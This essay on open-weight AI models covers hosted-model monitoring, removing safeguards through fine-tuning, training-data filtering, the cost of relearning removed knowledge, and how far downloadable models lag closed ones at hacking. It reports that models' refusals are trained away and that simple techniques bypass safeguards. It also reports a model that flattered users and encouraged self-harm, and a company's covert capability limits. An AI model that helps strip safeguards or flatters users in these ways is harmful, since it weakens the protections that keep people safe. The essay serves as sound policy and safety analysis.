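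Keeping the weights private doesn't necessarily keep a model's abilities private. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to record Claude's reasoning as training material for its own GLM models. Anthropic says Z.ai first tried to extract Fable 5's cyber abilities, but gave up because of the safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its account isn't neutral.

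The September report can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because it includes only what the company found or heard about. The cases suggest that a hosted model's operator is better at discovering and interrupting misuse than at preventing it. The rocket builders had already received a lot of help from Claude when Anthropic banned them, and they had built a simulation toolkit that worked without it. Even so, Anthropic learned what they were doing and could warn others. If they had done the same work with a published model on a private machine, its developer would probably never have found out.

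### Did being watched deter attackers?

Monitoring might also prevent misuse by discouraging people from using a hosted model at all, and Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that it did. Hackers could open fake accounts and word their requests cleverly, but the operator still logged everything. If the operator identified them later, defenders could learn their methods, goals and targets. He compares this to "hiding in a panopticon", a prison in which the guards can see every cell.

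Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed the risk for attackers. They could fine-tune it to accept any request and run it on eight Nvidia H200 AI chips "in a warehouse somewhere". The original file is 1.51 terabytes, too large for the chips' combined memory, but a version compressed to 8 bits per weight would fit. The hardware is far beyond a hobbyist's budget but well within that of a successful criminal group. Saxe also expects a black market in access to such models, which would spare smaller groups the expense.

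Anthropic's report supports Saxe's claim about how much attackers expose. Its investigators traced one hacking group to the Chinese city of Changsha and worked out that two members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic would have learned none of this if the group had used a private model.

It is harder to tell whether the fear of exposure kept many attackers away, because Anthropic's records don't include anyone it deterred. Saxe doesn't measure this either. A reader replying to him wondered why attackers hadn't already adopted DeepSeek's capable open-weight models as eagerly as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The reader suggested that large models are still hard to run, and that using them through another company's service brings back the risk of monitoring. If so, attackers do care about being watched, but most of them can't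 yet easily avoid it by downloading a model.

### The traces left by traffic and by private use

People who use the internet leave records. Every packet carries the addresses of its sender and destination so that routers can deliver it and the receiving machine can reply. Encryption hides the contents but leaves those addresses readable. An internet service provider can usually tell which customer was using an address at a particular time, and many websites log their visitors. A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's destination from the provider, but the company running the VPN can see it.

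A model on a private machine can run without sending the user's questions or its answers over the network. A model hub may have a record of the original download, but not of how the person used the file, and a copy passed on by disk leaves no download record. Someone who rents the hardware will appear in the rental company's accounts, though the company may not know what they are doing with it.

Some misuse of a privately run copy of a model may still be visible. If a criminal uses one to write fraudulent emails, the emails cross the internet and reach people who can report them. But a model can also search stolen records, analyse surveillance data or help plan an attack without anyone outside noticing. The internet's designers gave up a central means of stopping misuse, but traffic still left evidence that investigators could use afterwards. A developer that publishes weights gives up similar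 control and can also lose that evidence.

One of Anthropic's cases shows both sides of this difference. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and flags people who use encryption or VPNs. It also uses an AI model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The consultant had Claude remove the check for a warrant.

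Mali's phone users can hardly avoid leaving records on the mobile networks, but the model that writes the dossiers runs on local machines. Anthropic learned of the system only because the consultant had used a hosted model to build it. Anthropic banned the consultant's account but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the finished system.

### Who the missing switch protects

Users have their own reasons for not wanting a model that someone else can switch off. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was withdrawing. Most of them had nothing to do with the Amazon report or foreign military intelligence. Both models were down worldwide for 18 days, according to *Model Panic*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

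The decision went through few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other government agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to (S&P Global, 2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he also argued that the government had enormous power over such models but no coherent standard for using it. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

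Companies can also use their control in ways that customers dislike. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy only after researchers and developers accused it of sabotage. The reversal came two days before the government's order. Fable 5 also passes many biology requests to another model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

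Customers of a hosted service may not know which model they are using. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, of secretly sending almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Some of the requests contained private code and working passwords. Someone who runs their own copy of Kimi knows which model they are using and doesn't have to send Moonshot their requests.

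Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that access that can end overnight encourages foreign governments and businesses to look for alternatives, including Chinese open-weight models. R Street also thinks the shutdown helped Chinese developers. Neither source gives figures on how many customers left because of it, and both argue against tighter restrictions. Their reasoning is still sound for an organisation that can't tolerate an interruption. A company that has run its own copy of GLM-5.2 since June can keep using that exact model even if Z.ai goes bankrupt or the US government objects.

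A company that relies on an inference provider can still lose that service and have to find another or buy its own machines. Mali's intelligence service runs its models locally, so nobody outside the agency can switch off the model that writes its dossiers.

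## Can safeguards be added after a model is released?

The early internet had almost no protection against malicious users, but engineers later added much of it. If people could do the same for open-weight models, a developer's loss of control on release would matter less. Bucknall and colleagues studied why adding protection to the internet took so long. They divide the obstacles into practical ones, such as cost and the need to keep old systems working, and economic ones, which arise when nobody gains much by going first. Web encryption faced both kinds, and its history shows how people overcame them.

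### How the web got its encryption

When a browser fetches a page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, the page crosses the network as readable text, and anyone who runs a machine along the route can read or change it. HTTPS, the protected version, prevents this. The site sends a certificate, in which an organisation the browser trusts vouches for the site's identity. The browser and the site then agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they exchange. This fits the design principle that Saltzer and colleagues described, because the two ends provide all the protection and the routers between them need no changes.

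Netscape developed the encryption behind HTTPS in the 1990s, and HTTPS became a published standard in 2000. For years, few sites used it except to take payments, where the card industry's rules required it. According to Google (2025), 30–45% of page loads in its Chrome browser used HTTPS in 2015. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller ones didn't support HTTPS.

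The technology worked, but site owners had to buy a certificate and install it, a procedure that researchers considered too complex even for people who knew the field. Nobody could switch HTTP off either, because a browser that refused unprotected connections would have been useless on most of the web. The two versions had to run side by side, so an attacker could try to force a connection back to the old one. Site owners who did nothing lost very little, since it was usually the visitor who suffered if somebody spied on the connection.

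A few influential organisations changed this. Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and easier to get, browser makers started warning users about unprotected sites, and the US government required every federal website to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. The share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS reached 95–99% around 2020 and has hardly risen since. In October 2025, Google said it was time for Chrome to try a secure connection first for every user and warn them when a site doesn't offer one.

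Encryption at least helps a site and its visitors whatever other sites do, but some protections depend on what other networks do. Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can send traffic to the wrong place. To prevent this, the holder of a block of addresses can publish a signed record of which network may announce them. About half of all routes now have such a record, but NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* points out that the records are "useless" if other networks don't reject the announcements that contradict them.

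A network that rejects route announcements risks cutting off legitimate traffic by mistake, while much of the benefit goes to others. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, finds that operators around the world sign their own routes sooner than they filter other people's. It puts filtering at a little over 22% in Indonesia and 65% in Myanmar, the highest rate in that part of the region.

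### Why a published model stays as it was

Sometimes a network can force everyone to change. On 1 January 1983, the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, permanently disabled its original protocol, so every computer attached to it had to use TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries internet traffic. HTTPS spread through similar but milder pressure. A site that stayed on HTTP still worked, but its visitors saw a warning, and some presumably left. Both changes succeeded because a machine on a network is much less useful if others can't or won't connect to it.

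Someone with a downloaded model is under no such pressure. The model runs without exchanging anything with other copies, so it keeps working when everybody else moves to a safer version. Bucknall and colleagues drew their lessons for the Model Context Protocol and similar standards, which do become more useful as more people adopt them. Free tools, safer defaults and government mandates could help there, as they did with HTTPS, where site owners were willing to add protection or at least didn't mind. But these measures can't change a file on the computer of someone who objects to the protection.

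*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If testers found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could only ask people to switch to a corrected version.

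Releasing a corrected version would be enough for most people. Ordinary users replace their models quickly, as Vercel's six-week half-life suggests, and those who switch to a newer model for better translations also get its safeguards. Someone who keeps the old copy to do harm would face the new safeguards only if they wanted help that the old model can't give.

An old copy may also become more capable after its release. Muennighoff's team made a downloaded model better at mathematics using 1,000 worked examples and a small change to how it ran. Casper and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that a model can do significantly more than its developer's standard tests suggest, and add that these untapped capabilities are poorly understood in open-weight models. A copy kept for years could benefit from training methods and software that didn't exist when its developer decided it was safe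 to publish. Newer models will still overtake it, and defenders may have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit.

Safeguards were added to the internet slowly, and that work is still incomplete, but safeguards added to a model after its weights are published reach only the people who accept them. Any protection meant to constrain anyone else has to be in the weights before release.

### Training a model to resist change

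Users can often remove a model's refusals because training it to refuse leaves its harmful knowledge in place. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models with every safeguard deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

To measure how general the problem is, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to undo the safeguards of 21 open-weight models, each in nine different ways. Five of the models had extra defences against tampering. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. To rule out models that had become compliant but incompetent, they counted only modifications that lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 10% or less.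 Every model, including the five with extra defences, scored above 0.74 after at least one of these modifications.

These models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and a convincing answer to a harmful question may still be wrong. But the experiment suggests that refusals are unlikely to survive a determined effort to remove them.

Researchers have also tried to make models harder to tamper with. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model's weights to make such attacks less effective. However, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other teams found TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. It was also expensive and delicate to use.

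Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the field. The inventors of a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When outsiders test these defences, the best last only several hundred steps, where each step adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples. This is partly because inventors usually train a model against a narrow range of attacks, while an attacker can try anything. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

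### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried the more basic approach of removing documents relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. If a model has never learned a dangerous subject, modifying a copy can't expose that knowledge. They wanted a model that had little knowledge of biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

Training data runs to hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little computing. Software first searched every document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from specialised biology texts. Over 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small AI model then examined the rest and selected which ones to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the second check and removed every document the term search had flagged,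 between 8% and 10% of the total.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. The models had the same design and the same amount of training text, but the text was filtered for some and unfiltered for one, so any large difference in what they learned probably came from the filter.

The researchers tested for that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on topics related to biological weapons, whose questions are fairly harmless in themselves. A model can beat chance on this test without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while guessing at random would score 25%. The researchers therefore threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered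 models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not drop noticeably.

The researchers tested whether the effect of filtering would last by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected after training.

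The filtered models also held up against accidental damage, which matters because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm. After the researchers trained them on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the models knew no more about dangerous biology than before. Another defence, called circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of a forbidden subject. It quickly stopped working. A company that adapted a model with this safeguard for customer service could have disabled it without noticing.

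The team also tested whether teaching the models false biology would work better than only withholding information. It had an AI model rewrite biology papers with errors and added the results to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

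Removing whole documents from training data is crude. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them. A document filter meant to keep out French would have had to leave those phrases in or discard a lot of good English. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving related subjects such as biology.

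After token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering might leave models too ignorant of a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. The token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

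The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger. But GLM-5.2 has more than 100 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which is a long way to extrapolate.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

A model that resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning can still be cheap to attack. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more for very little extra money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one full attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models takes about ten hours on an H200 chip, which costs about $50 at $5 an hour.

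That figure assumes the attacker already has the right texts. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining them to be the harder part. The collection they used, together with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce and contained only fairly harmless material. Assembling dangerous documents would take more expertise. If they are right, the filter's strength depends mainly on how scarce the removed information is, and hardly at all on the price of computing.

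Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested a case where the information isn't scarce. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them to predict such things as the effect of a mutation. Developers typically publish the weights of such models, and some already leave out data on viruses when training them, as a precaution. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

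Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities largely intact, and the effect again grew with model size. But further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. Most of the sequences are public, so an attacker wouldn't need to spend much on data either. The cost of retraining rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. For now, they conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and may have to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data.

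The most recently tested method makes relearning harder by working against the unwanted knowledge throughout training. Normally, each training step adjusts the weights so that the model predicts a piece of text a little better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models this way on data with the medical documents removed. After every 50 steps, they took one step that used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

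They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Among models with 1 billion weights, one trained only with data filtering needed about 100,000 tokens, while one trained with their method needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The gap was only threefold for their smallest model, so this method too improved with size. It hardly affected predictions of general text, but predictions of biology text, which overlaps with medicine, became somewhat worse.

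The model that had only been through filtering caught up after the equivalent of one short novel. Twenty times that is still a small amount of text. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 2.09 million tokens come to about 1.5 million words, or fewer than 20 novels.

The two experiments measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood further training on 305 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next piece of a medical paper, and some of that skill is probably familiarity with vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up before it learns many facts. Their comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the absolute numbers. On medical exam questions, their model still did worse than the filtering-only model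 even after much longer retraining, although it ended up no worse than one trained with Rathi and Radford's token filtering.

### Where filtering doesn't help

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data doesn't prevent the model from using information about that subject in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but none of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts. This is a serious gap because people now routinely connect models to search engines.

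O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and a model trained on the subject may likewise search better than one that wasn't. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering would still make a model with search less useful to a novice, but the size of the effect is unknown.

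Filtering also works better for facts than for general behaviour or skills. Other researchers filtered abusive text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being offensive takes no specialised knowledge, whereas a laboratory procedure depends on precise details found in relatively few documents.

Hacking may be the hardest case because finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skill whether the person wants to repair it or exploit it. Both depend on understanding code, which many customers want a model to do. Casper and colleagues list how to separate such closely related abilities as an open question. The most durable safeguard so far is therefore best suited to biology, but the US government's order against Fable 5 and CAISI's concerns about GLM-5.2 were both about cyberattacks.

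Even in biology, how well filtering works depends on how carefully the developer does it. Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, and that developers rarely disclose enough about their filters for anyone to work out why some succeed and others fail.

Some researchers are trying to train models so that dangerous knowledge collects in one small part, which the developer can remove before release. The public could then download the reduced version, while trusted users could get access to the complete one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents this kind of control as a way to release capable models more widely while reducing misuse. As with filtering, the protection depends on how easily someone can train the reduced version on the missing subject.

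### One chance to get it right

Casper and colleagues count 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several concern the period before the weights are public, when the developer can still decide not to release them. A company can host a model first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only after improving the safeguards. Z.ai hosted GLM-5.2 for three days before publishing the weights, which left little time to learn about misuse.

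A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few of its layers on a server, so that nobody could run the model without connecting to it. This would preserve some control, but it slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily outsiders could reconstruct the missing layers. Another option is to encrypt the weights so that they work only with the developer's help, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far smaller than any useful chatbot. As long as either method works, users can't run the model independently, so it isn't really open-weight.

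The developer can also attack its own model before anyone else does. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of such a test. OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing and fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. It released gpt-oss because the fine-tuned version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, according to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

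OpenAI did more than most developers by running this test, but the standard it applied gets weaker over time because developers compare each new model with existing ones, including any that turned out to be too dangerous.

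## How soon can a frontier capability be downloaded, and can defenders adapt in time?

If developers can't repair copies of a model already in circulation, the remaining option is to protect whatever those copies might be used against. Internet users did something similar. They connected first and dealt with the dangers later, and HTTPS took about two decades to become nearly universal. Many badly protected websites got through those years unharmed, probably because few people had both the skill and the time to break into one.

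A model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own makes skilled attacks much less scarce. Defenders get some warning because the most capable models have so far been closed when first released. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and in a downloadable one. If this lag is long enough, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before a similar model is available to everyone.

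### Measuring the lag

The most detailed measurement for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well.

It first gave them 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled software does. Eighteen suited a person with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 required one to three years of experience, 19 required three to ten, and 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out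 four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

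AISI concluded that open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other providers for the open models, so real costs may differ.

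The study probably slightly understates what the open models can do, because AISI didn't tune its software to get the best out of them. But it may overstate the danger, because the simulated network had no defenders fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

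CAISI, the American evaluator, also found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of four months. CAISI didn't report a seven-month figure because it didn't test models on a simulated network. Its cyber score combines results from several sets of separate problems, such as building exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The score is calculated with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each problem's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which problems. The two governments' results therefore agree on individual hacking tasks, and the longer lag appears only when a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself.

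CAISI found GLM-5.2 closest in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a public set of programming problems (75% to 87%) and by 19 points on an unpublished set that CAISI wrote (42% to 61%). Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may make the lag look shorter than it is.

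### Later models

A few weeks later the two institutes tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the frontier. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. When asked to build exploits for the 41 Chrome flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average, with their outer safeguards switched off for the test.

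Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten runs. One success is too few for a reliable estimate, but if the true rate is about 10%, someone who ran the model 22 times would have a roughly 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Cheap models make that many runs affordable, but in a real company the failed attempts might alert someone.

General ability spreads faster. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after the first public closed model with the same score on a broad index each open model's weights were released. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on this measure, although it was much weaker than the best closed models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may explain the gap. That would fit with Z.ai's reported failure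 to extract Fable 5's hacking ability.

Published lags also differ because people count to different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but 93 days behind on 3 December because no better open model had come out in the meantime. The most recent figure for hacking, from the research group Epoch AI, also depends on the date. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open model in October was GLM-5.3. It scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so open models were six to seven months behind. If we count to late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the lag is roughly four to six months.

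| Source | Ability measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, combined score | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking, combined score | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months, counted to October |
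| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement to further training. The company had trained the model to find software flaws, and its ability to exploit them grew faster than Z.ai expected. Given six hours for each of 869 problems, GLM-5.3 built working attacks for 130, up from 39 for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Mythos 5 built 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

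The base model had been public for two months when Z.ai announced this. Anyone with the same training methods and enough computing power could have improved their own copy of GLM-5.2 in the same way. Few people have either, but CAISI's measurement of GLM-5.2 in early July clearly didn't show how capable the model could become with further training.

Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners could use the model during the delay. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release. The new protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training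 it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training could be built into the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model. It published the weights on 28 August. Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

Z.ai presented the model as a benefit to defenders. On the day of the announcement, it opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. It rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high severity. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for maintainers who asked.

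By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the course provider DeepLearning.AI.

A month after the release, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, and that defenders can benefit from it too. The comparison with Claude is fair only for people who use either model through a company's service, since someone with a private copy of GLM-5.3 can train the refusals away.

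In October the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. In other tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a nuisance for attackers as well as ordinary customers.

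Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Z.ai sells subscriptions and access to its models, and a popular free download advertises both. It went public in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by July, when it wanted to raise more money in Shanghai. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million. Anthropic and OpenAI sell hosted models that compete with free ones, so they would gain if customers or governments came to see downloadable models as dangerous. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, contrasts the caution of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the enthusiasm of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Irregular works in AI security, where business grows as people worry more about AI attacks. AISI and CAISI don't sell models, although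 CAISI belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American companies.

### How much time did defenders have?

A calculation can begin on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. According to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), Anthropic withheld it from general sale and offered it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing.

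Three quantities decide whether a defender finishes in time:

- the open-weight lag, from the closed model's appearance to that of a comparable download
- the access delay, from the closed model's appearance until this particular defender can use it or something equivalent
- the repair time, which covers finding the flaws, fixing them and getting the fixes onto the machines that need them

The adaptation window is the lag minus the access delay. The defender's margin is that window minus the repair time. If the margin is negative, attackers can download the capability before defenders have repaired all the flaws.

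It isn't clear when, or whether, open models caught up with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. On the test with 41 Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54% in Z.ai's evaluation and Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's, though the set-ups differed. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as the kind of model Glasswing was preparing for. But Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cyber index, five points more than GLM-5.3, and by that measure no open model had caught up by 23 October, 199 days after the announcement.

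The table below uses several lags, access delays and repair times. The lags of four, seven and ten months come from AISI's ranges and equal 122, 214 and 306 days counted from 7 April. The access delays and repair times are illustrative. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, so 90 days for the whole repair is optimistic. An organisation with old equipment, such as a hospital or a factory, could easily take 180 days.

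| Defender's situation | Lag (days) | Access delay | Adaptation window | Repair time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partner, quick repair | 143 | 0 | 143 | 90 | +53 |
| Glasswing partner, slow repair | 143 | 0 | 143 | 180 | −37 |
| Access after two months, quick repair | 143 | 60 | 83 | 90 | −7 |
| The same, with a four-month lag | 122 | 60 | 62 | 90 | −28 |
| The same, with a seven-month lag | 214 | 60 | 154 | 90 | +64 |
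| Access after two months, slow repair, ten-month lag | 306 | 60 | 246 | 180 | +66 |

At the longest lag AISI measured in 2025, even an organisation that got access late and repaired slowly would have finished two months before the capability could be downloaded. At the lag GLM-5.3 suggests, a fast organisation that waited two months for access would finish slightly too late. Access matters as much as the lag, because getting access a day later reduces the margin by a day, just as a lag one day shorter does. Mythos Preview's limited release kept the model from attackers, but also from most of the people responsible for repairs. Defenders who relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 lost another 18 days to the June shutdown.

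Without Z.ai's two-week hold, the lag would have been 129 days, and the organisation that missed by 7 days would have missed by 21. A legal requirement to test models before publication would lengthen the lag in the same way.

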